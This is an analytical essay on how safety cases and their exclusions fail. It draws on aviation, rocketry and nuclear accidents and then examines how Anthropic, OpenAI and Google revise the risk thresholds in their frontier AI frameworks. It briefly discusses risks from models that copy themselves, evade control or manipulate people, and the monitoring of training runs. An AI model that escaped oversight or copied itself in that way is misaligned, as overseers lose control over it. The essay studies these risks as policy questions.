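Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Haddon-Cave inquiry's finding that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. The inquiry objected to how the team had approached the Nimrod's safety case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the team set out to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe, rather than search for gaps.

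### Confirmation bias and the case for an opponent

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, criticises safety cases in general because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe.

Barrett and colleagues also worry that a company trying to show that its model can't help hackers might unintentionally choose test tasks so difficult that even a dangerous model would fail them. Greenblatt goes further and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the versions that AI developers write at the end.

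Defenders of safety cases propose to correct the bias by having the developer make the strongest argument it can while other people try equally hard to refute it. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, first by the people who wrote the safety case, then by colleagues who did not, and finally by outsiders. As evidence that this can work, they cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system might launch by accident. A person involved in challenging that safety case partly credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

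Opponents can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the developer has not established its conclusion. DeepMind's reviewers wrote three. They argued that its tests could not prove that the model lacked dangerous abilities, that it relied on human oversight without showing that the oversight worked, and that testing a model does not replace checking the organisation that builds and runs it. None was meant to show that Gemini would cause severe harm.

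In the first counter-case, the reviewers point out that engineers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. No AI developer could do this for each model, so anyone who insists on that standard is in effect demanding other kinds of evidence, such as an understanding of the model's internal workings.

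The comparison with a court also has limits. A prosecutor can demand documents, and a neutral judge decides the outcome. DeepMind's reviewers worked mainly from published papers. METR saw some confidential material, but Anthropic still decided what to do with its model. The Nimrod team also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*), but the safety case still missed the main dangers.

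An opponent who starts from the developer's list of hazards may miss whatever it omits, as people did in the fault-tree experiments. DeepMind's reviewers therefore recommend that outsiders work out their own routes to harm before they read the developer's. But even a single round of their review took three months, and DeepMind's argument was meant to cover only successors that appeared within four months. The argument was almost a year old when the reviewers published.

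## Exclusions carried over to a changed system

Most safety analyses have no expiry date, unlike DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Engineers reuse them, including their exclusions, when they build the next version of a system. This is usually sensible, since repeating every analysis would take a lot of work and mostly confirm what they already knew. But it is a mistake when an exclusion depended on a feature of the old system that the new one lacks.

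### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's uncrewed Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded at a height of about 3,700 metres. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the independent inquiry board.

Ariane 5 measured its movements with two identical guidance units, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned each unit before lift-off and had no use afterwards. Ariane 4's engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart the countdown without a fresh alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

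The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables for which such a conversion could fail. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The horizontal value stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number grew too large in the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, in the active one. Both units shut down, as their specification required after any software error. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

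Several companies had agreed on the assumption that the value would stay small, but the source code did not mention the justification, which made it hard for an outside reviewer to find. The partners also agreed to exclude Ariane 5's trajectory outright from the requirements for the guidance units, so nobody tested the units against the flight they were going to make.

Simulations of the whole flight-control system could still have revealed the problem. The project had planned to include the real guidance units in them, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. Engineers argued that the units would already have passed their own tests, that the simulator could not send them precise enough signals, and that only a model could imitate their failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision risky. The units' own tests did not simulate the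 flight. Each gap seemed acceptable because of the other tests, so the real units were never tested under simulated flight conditions.

The 1992 decision to remove the real units from the simulation should have prompted a review of what the earlier tests covered. A careful review would have found that the trajectory was missing. According to Lions, the project's reviewers did not fully analyse the software's limitations or realise that the tests were too narrow to expose them. The programme's engineers also tended to consider software correct until somebody found a fault. They had prepared mainly for random hardware failures. An identical backup protects well against those, but it has the same design errors as the original and fails in the same way.

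### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from a sensor activated a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's new, larger engines tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. In March 2016, after flight tests had shown poor handling near a stall, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far.

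| | Original design | After the 2016 change |
|---|---|---|
| Where MCAS operated | High speed | High and low speed |
| Furthest it could move the stabiliser at once | 0.6° | 2.5° at low speed, 0.65° at high speed |
| Time to reach that limit, at 0.27° a second | About 2 seconds | Up to about 9 seconds |
| Movement before a pilot responds, if that takes 4 seconds | 0.6° | About 1.1° at low speed |

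Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. A higher rating would have required a more rigorous analysis of what could cause the failure. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the rating depended on assumptions about pilots that were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately adjust the trim (the stabiliser's setting) to relieve the force on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary.

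The four seconds in the table come from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international team of aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the team found no studies to support these figures. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on a routine flight does not know which fault is coming.

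This assumption mattered less under the original design, because the stabiliser would stop after about two seconds even if the pilot did nothing. After the change it could keep moving for nine seconds, so a slow response left the aircraft much further out of trim. Boeing had reason to think the rating still held. It treated high speed as the critical case because a given movement of the stabiliser has a stronger effect there, and the limit at high speed had hardly changed. The NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated MCAS in a simulator after the change and kept the rating. But the JATR team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version of the software that included the low-speed function.

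### The failures Boeing did not combine

In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. On the real flights, the sensor's false readings also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first while the nose was going down.

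Boeing also considered repeated activations no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would fully correct the trim each time. In the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations.

Boeing's separate analysis of combined failures had another gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it examined only what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that the company judged this potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was extremely unlikely. Since the worst case already had the highest rating, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a much more likely failure dangerous, because false readings from one sensor were now enough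 to move the stabiliser. Analysing the worst case covers milder ones only if the defences against it also work for them, and Boeing was relying on two sensors rarely failing together, which gave no protection when only one failed.

The certification rules made this easy to miss. When a manufacturer updates an approved aircraft, it has to reassess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect. Boeing had not changed the sensors and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require Boeing to reassess them, even though they affected MCAS. The JATR team recommended that regulators also require manufacturers to examine "areas affecting a change".

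### Why nobody reopened the rating

Boeing should have reopened the whole assessment in March 2016. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker. The company also did not add the low-speed function to some of the certification documents.

The FAA was badly placed to intervene. It relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, according to the inspector general's findings quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but its key certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not known (AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020)). The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, while the Boeing unit that did certification work on the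 FAA's behalf had about 1,500.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the DOT Office of Inspector General, concludes that Boeing and the FAA both followed the established certification process, and that limitations in that process led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. A company can therefore follow its rules for handling changes and still carry an outdated exclusion into a new design.

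Both organisations had a second chance after the Lion Air crash. Nine days later, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision describing the effects of a false sensor reading and instructing pilots to switch off the electric trim. The revision still relied on pilots to contain the failure. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the control column. They apparently switched it back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS activated again.

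Boeing's assumption had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But they countered several activations before switching it off, and their success did not show that most crews would manage it.

### Management of change

Chemical plants use a procedure called management of change to try to catch such problems before a modification goes into service. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people after workers had installed a poorly designed temporary pipe, helped encourage its use. Under American rules for hazardous chemical processes, an operator must write down the technical basis for a proposed change, consider its effects on safety, and get it authorised. The operator must also update the relevant documents and train the affected workers.

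The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. Without some such exemption, staff would have to write an assessment for every new valve. But the exemption can also let a carried-over exclusion go unreviewed. Ariane 5's guidance unit was practically identical to its predecessor, and the dangerous change was in the rocket around it. A useful procedure therefore has to cover changes to the setting as well as to the part.

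After the MAX crashes, the FAA came closer to this approach. It kept the job of checking the redesign instead of delegating it to Boeing. According to HSToday, it also required Boeing to document how the proposed changes affected the aircraft's speed trim system, which MCAS extended, and how that affected safety. In November 2020, the FAA approved the redesigned aircraft, 20 months after grounding the fleet.

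A revisit trigger can make the procedure depend less on somebody noticing a problem. For Ariane, the specification could have stated the highest horizontal value the guidance software could handle and required engineers to reopen the analysis if a new trajectory might exceed it. The Lions board made a similar recommendation, that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, check it against the restrictions on the equipment, and include trajectory data in the specifications. For MCAS, Boeing could have required a full reassessment if anyone raised the limit above 0.6 degrees.

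Such a trigger works only if the people making the change know about it and someone else can insist on the review. The JATR team could not determine whether Boeing had an independent group coordinating its safety analyses. The teams that designed each system also assessed its safety.

### Periodic reviews and the flood at Blayais

Event triggers miss changes that nobody makes deliberately, such as new evidence about floods or the gradual ageing of equipment. Nuclear operators in many countries therefore carry out a periodic safety review, usually every ten years. They compare the plant with current standards and knowledge, and with its original licence. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that the review include the plant's hazard analysis and lessons from other plants.

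Scheduling regular reviews does not guarantee that anyone will reopen an exclusion. At Buncefield, the British regulator recalculated its safety distance several times without reconsidering its exclusion of an explosion. If reviews are ten years apart, an assumption that fails in the second year could also go unexamined for eight more, so scheduled reviews work best alongside reviews triggered by particular events.

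A flood in France led to a more thorough reassessment. On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dykes of the Blayais nuclear plant, north of Bordeaux. The water flooded parts of two of the four reactor units and disabled some of their safety pumps, but the remaining equipment kept the reactors cool. The plant's designers had allowed for a high tide and a storm surge but not properly for wind-driven waves on top of them. Électricité de France (EDF), the operator, had concluded the year before that the dykes needed to be higher but had postponed the work.

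EDF raised the dykes at Blayais and sealed openings through which water had entered. More importantly, the flood led EDF and the French authorities to reassess flooding at the country's other nuclear plants, which had stayed dry. They considered more causes, including wind-driven waves, heavy local rain, rising groundwater and burst tanks or pipes on the site, and combinations of these.

This was only a partial success. EDF did not act on a weakness it already knew about until a flood occurred, and some of the protective work at French plants was still unfinished when Fukushima flooded in 2011. The regulator's new guide to flood protection appeared in 2013, more than 13 years after the storm. Still, the French response was broader than the change to the flight manual after the Lion Air crash, because the authorities and EDF looked for the same kind of mistake elsewhere.

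### Hindsight and the missing count

Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes the decisive warning easier to pick out than it was at the time. Fischhoff, who later studied the car fault trees, demonstrated this effect in 1975 by giving people accounts of historical events. People who were told the outcome rated its prior likelihood much higher than people who were not. The 1992 decision about Ariane's simulations was one of thousands its engineers made, and most of the others caused no trouble.

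Accident reports also over-represent exclusions that failed. Suppose engineers carry 10,000 exclusions over to new systems, and ten of them each lead to one accident. If there are 20 accidents altogether, half the reports will involve a carried-over exclusion, even though only one in 1,000 carried-over exclusions led to an accident. Reviewing all 10,000 in depth might not be worth the effort, and could take engineers away from more important hazards.

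Aviation's overall safety record supports this objection. The JATR team cites a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, in an industry that routinely updates older designs and reuses parts of their analyses.

The cases are better evidence of how exclusions fail than of how often they fail. They are most convincing where the criticism relies on what people knew at the time. Ariane's engineers knew that the new rocket would follow a different trajectory, and the board judged that a ground test of the guidance unit had been feasible. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual trajectory, so the claim that such a test would have exposed it does not depend on hindsight. In its report on the MAX, the US House Transportation Committee describes a "catastrophic" ten-second MCAS scenario that came from one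 of Boeing's test pilots. EDF likewise knew before the storm that its dykes were too low.

Claims about how people would have behaved are harder to test. The JATR team believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but the reviewers knew about both crashes. Without that knowledge, an FAA engineer in 2016 might have accepted Boeing's argument that high speed was the critical case.

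There appears to be no published count of how often excluded scenarios cause accidents. To produce one, researchers would need a list of everything that a large sample of safety analyses left out, and many analysts don't keep such lists. The researchers would also have to decide when an accident matches an excluded scenario, for example if an analyst excluded a 12-metre wave and a 14-metre wave later flooded the plant.

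Records of near misses come closest, because they include events that ended well. The American nuclear regulator's precursor programme studies events that could have led to reactor damage if more equipment had failed. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains how analysts did this with operating records from 1969 to 1979. They placed each event in an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety function could work or fail. They estimated the chance of failure at each branch from the number of recorded failures and the estimated number of times plants had needed or tested that function. If an event left a reactor with two independent defences that each fail once in 100 uses, the chance of damage was about one in 10,000.

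Such a programme could also record whether the plant's own safety analysis had excluded the event. This would show how often serious near misses come from scenarios that analysts had deliberately excluded, though not what share of all exclusions fail.

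## Whether AI developers revisit what they left out

AI developers release new models every few months, so they have to decide far more often than aircraft makers whether to keep an exclusion. They also rewrite their frameworks often. Anthropic has issued nine editions since September 2023, Google four since May 2024, and OpenAI two since December 2023, plus a separate framework for regulators. All three companies have changed what they leave out, but usually because of a new law, an incident or a model close to a threshold. None has set a date for reviewing its exclusions one by one.

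### Three years of changes

The table traces the main gaps. Developers seldom explain what prompted a change, so some entries in the last column are inferences from dates.

| What the developer left out | First appeared | What happened later | Apparent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: cyberattack | October 2024, on a list of abilities to investigate, with no threshold | Widened in February 2026, when it left the list | Decision to concentrate on fewer threats |
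| Anthropic: skilled or state-controlled insiders | By March 2025 | Widened in May 2025; footnote gone in February 2026 | A model about to need the protections |
| Anthropic: nuclear and radiological weapons | February 2026 | Left alone | Rewrite of the whole policy |
| Anthropic: automated research outside AI | February 2026 | Left alone in four revisions | None |
| Anthropic: internal models whose only added danger is help with weapons | Between February and July 2026 | Left alone | None stated |
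| OpenAI: persuasion | April 2025 | Left alone in the main framework; listed in the one for regulators in May 2026 | New criteria, partly modelled on Meta's; then law |
| OpenAI: nuclear and radiological weapons | April 2025 | The same | The same |
| OpenAI: monitoring of some training and test runs | Disclosed in August 2026 | Narrowed the same month | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
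| Google: chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | May 2024 | Ended in February 2025 | None stated |
| Google: manipulation | May 2024 | Ended in September 2025 | Its own research, and probably European rules |
| Google: harm that is significant but not severe | May 2024 | Narrowed in April 2026 | None stated |
| All three: models that survive and copy themselves | October 2024 (Anthropic), February 2025 (Google), April 2025 (OpenAI) | Partly covered again under misalignment or loss of control | Threat judged immature, or the threshold set too low |

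Google has mostly added to its coverage while Anthropic has mostly cut back, partly because Google started with a shorter list. Google's first edition covered biological weapons but not chemical or nuclear ones, whereas Anthropic's early editions covered all three.

All three companies adopted the exclusion in the last row within about six months. Anthropic said it had set its original threshold for self-copying models while it was still working out the real threats, and no longer thought this level of ability required stronger safeguards. OpenAI considered its threat models for such behaviour too immature for full tracking. Both reasons are plausible, but OpenAI's depends on how well it understood the danger rather than how dangerous the ability was, so better research could overturn it.

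OpenAI's August change had the clearest cause. The company disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or every other use of its models with tools. After the break-in, it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models could use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

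OpenAI also promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. The update was arguably late. In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

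The 2025 statement was an expectation, not a commitment, and OpenAI did announce safeguards for Astra before releasing it. But the framework required staff to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and the framework did not specify any. OpenAI left the choice of safeguards for later and made it in a few weeks, when Astra was already in development.

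### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in the first edition of its framework. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, which was some evidence that the category mattered. It removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI's main reason for leaving out persuasion was that it did not fit the company's new criteria, particularly the definition of severe harm, which requires either thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A campaign that swung a national election might cause neither. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It would handle the rest through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence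 operations.

OpenAI acknowledged that its criteria drew partly on Meta's framework, which also leaves out manipulation. A company that borrows another's criteria can therefore adopt the same exclusions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas, and warned that its list of changes was incomplete. The list does mention persuasion, though.

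In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm could reasonably be expected. It said the threshold built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. In July, the European Union's Code of Practice had named harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess, and Google had agreed to sign. Google did not give the Code as its reason for adding the threshold, but the Code probably made the addition easier to justify.

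OpenAI and Google both expect society to be able to defend itself against manipulation to some extent, so they disagree less than their lists suggest. For OpenAI, this was a reason to leave persuasion out. Google used it to decide how well to secure the model's weights, arguing that very costly security is not warranted because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and social defences are viable. Google also calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage. Even so, Google has to assess new models against that threshold, while OpenAI's main framework requires no such assessment.

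In May 2026 OpenAI put harmful manipulation back on a list of risks, but in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian law. The framework covers election interference as a form of manipulation. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks in the document, each of which it divides into three tiers of model ability. The section on manipulation refers to "this risk tier" without defining one.

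OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release works better than testing it beforehand, which is at least partly right for influence operations. An operation may consist of hundreds of accounts posting unremarkable messages, which a test of one model talking with one person would not reveal. Anthropic's influence test, which was too easy and used simulated people, suggests that good tests are hard to build. But a company that relies entirely on monitoring will learn that a model is unusually manipulative only after people have started using it. OpenAI could measure how far a new model shifts people's opinions without treating the result as proof of how an election campaign would go.

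### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

In May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic made several changes to the wording of its threshold for models that help people develop new chemical or biological weapons. Its brief explanation was that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help" threat actors | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
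| Who it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The first change makes the threshold harder to reach. A model that saves a weapons team a year of work but cannot replace its leading virologist would probably meet the old standard of significant help, but not the new standard of substituting for the specialist. The last change makes the threshold easier to reach, because a model that could replace the specialist now counts even if the resulting weapon would be no deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic therefore widened one exclusion and narrowed another in the same paragraph.

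The new wording's comparison with a specialist gives assessors something more definite to judge than "significantly help". That phrase is vague, since a search engine also helps, and two assessors could easily disagree about where significant help begins. But the comparison fits some attackers badly. A government programme that already employs a world-leading specialist doesn't need a substitute, though it could still use a model to finish years earlier.

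Anthropic has placed Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 below the reworded threshold. It does not appear to have published an assessment of the same model against both wordings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change let through a model that would have crossed the old threshold. The wording could matter for Mythos 5.2, because some experts might call the time it saved teams in Anthropic's exercise significant help, but none would call it a replacement for a leading specialist. However, the teams' low feasibility scores count against a crossing under either wording.

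The answer would have a moderate effect on Anthropic's conduct. At this threshold, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. It could settle the question with little effort by assessing its next model against both versions and publishing the results.

### A research threshold that keeps moving

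Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research even more often. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower, entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy with one that had no entry-level threshold. Anthropic noted that it might make sense to add earlier or more measurable thresholds, but did not mention that it had just removed one.

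Anthropic would have had to argue that misalignment risks were under control for any model that crossed the lower level, and it now includes that analysis in its Risk Reports. But outsiders lost an early marker of progress toward full automation just as the models were getting close to that level.

The higher threshold then changed too. In February Anthropic defined it as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April it clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In the current edition's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which makes overall progress ninefold. Two years of progress in one would then be 81-fold (9 × 9).

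In July Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools double it, so the pace stays the same. The company decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue without speeding up. To cross it, progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to the research.

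METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it would have without AI. Even if the true figure were 3, Anthropic might not have crossed its threshold, which compares the pace of research with its past pace. That threshold makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration. It is less useful for detecting how heavily the company depends on its models, which affects how much damage a misaligned model could do. The policy has a separate threshold for that danger, but it doesn't specify a number.

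### What makes a developer look again

Google has the most detailed triggers for reassessment. Each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, may produce a new version of a model Google has already assessed. Staff then carry out what Google calls a material capability change assessment. They look at where the version came from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general tests. If it has gained important abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks, Google repeats the full assessment of dangerous capabilities.

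Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, so that a model does not cross one unnoticed between assessments. For example, if a test score of 80 marks the critical level and models gain six points between full assessments, the alert has to be at 74 or lower. If progress doubles, it has to be at 68 or lower. When progress speeds up, Google lowers alert thresholds or tests more often. It can also raise an alert threshold that a model has reached if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level.

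Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule, publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

In February, Anthropic's policy required it to report on internal models that posed significant additional risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for weapons. By July, the requirement covered only risks from misalignment and automated research. None of the four changelog entries in between expressly mentions this change. The closest is a line in May about refining the approach to "off-cycle updates". If an employee used an unreleased model that was much better at designing weapons, the policy would no longer require Anthropic to report on it for that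 reason.

All these triggers work by asking whether a model has changed enough for staff to check it again against the existing list. A new danger in an area with no threshold would not set off an alert, because there is no threshold for the alert to precede. Only separate rules about the list itself could help, and those are weaker:

- Google must review its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. It may then update its risk domains. It also promises to keep looking for other areas where serious risks could arise.
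- OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant. It also reviews a second list of dangers that it researches but does not track, and its safety advisers consider whether the findings call for a change.
- Anthropic must state in each Risk Report how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. It does not have to reconsider the ones it left out.

OpenAI's second list comes closest to a scheduled review of exclusions, although it sets no dates. OpenAI has to look again at the risks on that list, which include nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. Persuasion is on neither list. The first edition of the framework went further and included a continuing search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk as one of its core elements.

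Anthropic has also dropped a stronger rule. In March 2025 it committed to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards, an event nobody at the company could miss. The current policy has no such commitment. Anthropic has stopped defining future sets of safeguards in advance, so the event that would have triggered the review no longer exists in the same form.

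### Weaker commitments and the case for adapting

Stelling and colleagues, who scored the industry's frameworks for SaferAI, found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The change to Anthropic's duty to report on internal models fits that description. So does the removal of its entry-level research threshold, at least judging by the policy's changelog.

The developers reply that fixed rules would be bad for safety in a field that moves this fast. Anthropic's experience in 2024 supports them. Its first policy required testing every three months, and the company finished one round three days late because staff were improving the tests. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, partly because a predefined test can miss a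 new risk. A longer interval leaves more time for a model to change unobserved, but Anthropic gave a reason that outsiders could assess and openly listed where it had fallen short.

The February 2026 rewrite was much more controversial. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite written in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replies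 that many people had relied on the old promises in making important decisions.

A company may reserve the right to change a promise and still mislead people about how likely it is to do so. For exclusions, it is more useful to ask whether the company says what it learned. When Anthropic stopped requiring protection against distillation for its less capable models in October 2024, it explained that those models had not reached dangerous capabilities, so anyone could revisit the decision once the models improved. The May 2026 phrase about tracking the threat model better does not give readers a comparable claim to check.

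### What the Code of Practice and SB 53 require

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, limits how freely the developers who sign it can choose which risks to assess. They must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others, starting from broad categories such as public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

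A signatory therefore cannot leave out manipulation just because its own criteria exclude it, though it still has a lot of freedom in how it assesses the risk, as OpenAI's missing tiers show. The Code requires developers to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must also explain why they accept a model's remaining risks and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This last duty is very close to a revisit trigger, but it applies to risks that a developer has analysed and accepted, not to those it has left out.

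California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower list. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades control, or a model that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The list omits manipulation. It also omits attacks in which a human hacker directs the model throughout, so the law has much the same gap as Anthropic's policy.

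SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to describe any criteria that trigger an update. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues often found this kind of justification missing.

However, the duty applies only to the framework a company designates for the law. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic also handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. Either company could drop a risk from its better-known voluntary policy without owing California an explanation, as long as the legal document stayed the same. OpenAI still calls its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

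No public case in the EU or California appears to have depended on whether a developer was justified in leaving a risk out of its framework. The European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic concern how the companies contained their tests. In California, only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

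## Whether stating exclusions makes a safety argument better

The law rarely makes developers justify what they leave out, so the value of a stated exclusion depends mostly on who reads it and what they do next. Some people expect disclosure to improve a safety argument, others fear that it reassures people too easily, and others think developers should keep their documents short. All three positions rest on claims about how readers and companies behave, and some of those claims are much better supported than others.

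### The case for disclosure

The argument for stating exclusions has three premises:

1. An outsider can check a limit that the developer has stated.
2. Somebody with the necessary skill will check it.
3. The developer will respond to what that person finds.

Many stated limits are too vague to satisfy the first premise. Outsiders disagreed about who counted as an "insider" under Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, and the company's own staff were confused too. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recalls that some people thought the standard was meant to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights. Others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders, which was the question the footnote addressed. Still, even a vague statement gives readers specific wording to challenge. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026,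 readers pointed out that its threshold for automated research could be read in two ways. Anthropic clarified the wording just over five weeks later.

The second premise is uncertain because checking takes time, expertise and often confidential information, and nobody is obliged to do it. One good reader may be enough, though. Greenblatt objected to the insider footnote the day after Anthropic put the standard into effect, and METR noticed that an assumption had disappeared between two of the company's reports. But safety researchers watch Anthropic closely, and less prominent developers may have exclusions that no expert has read.

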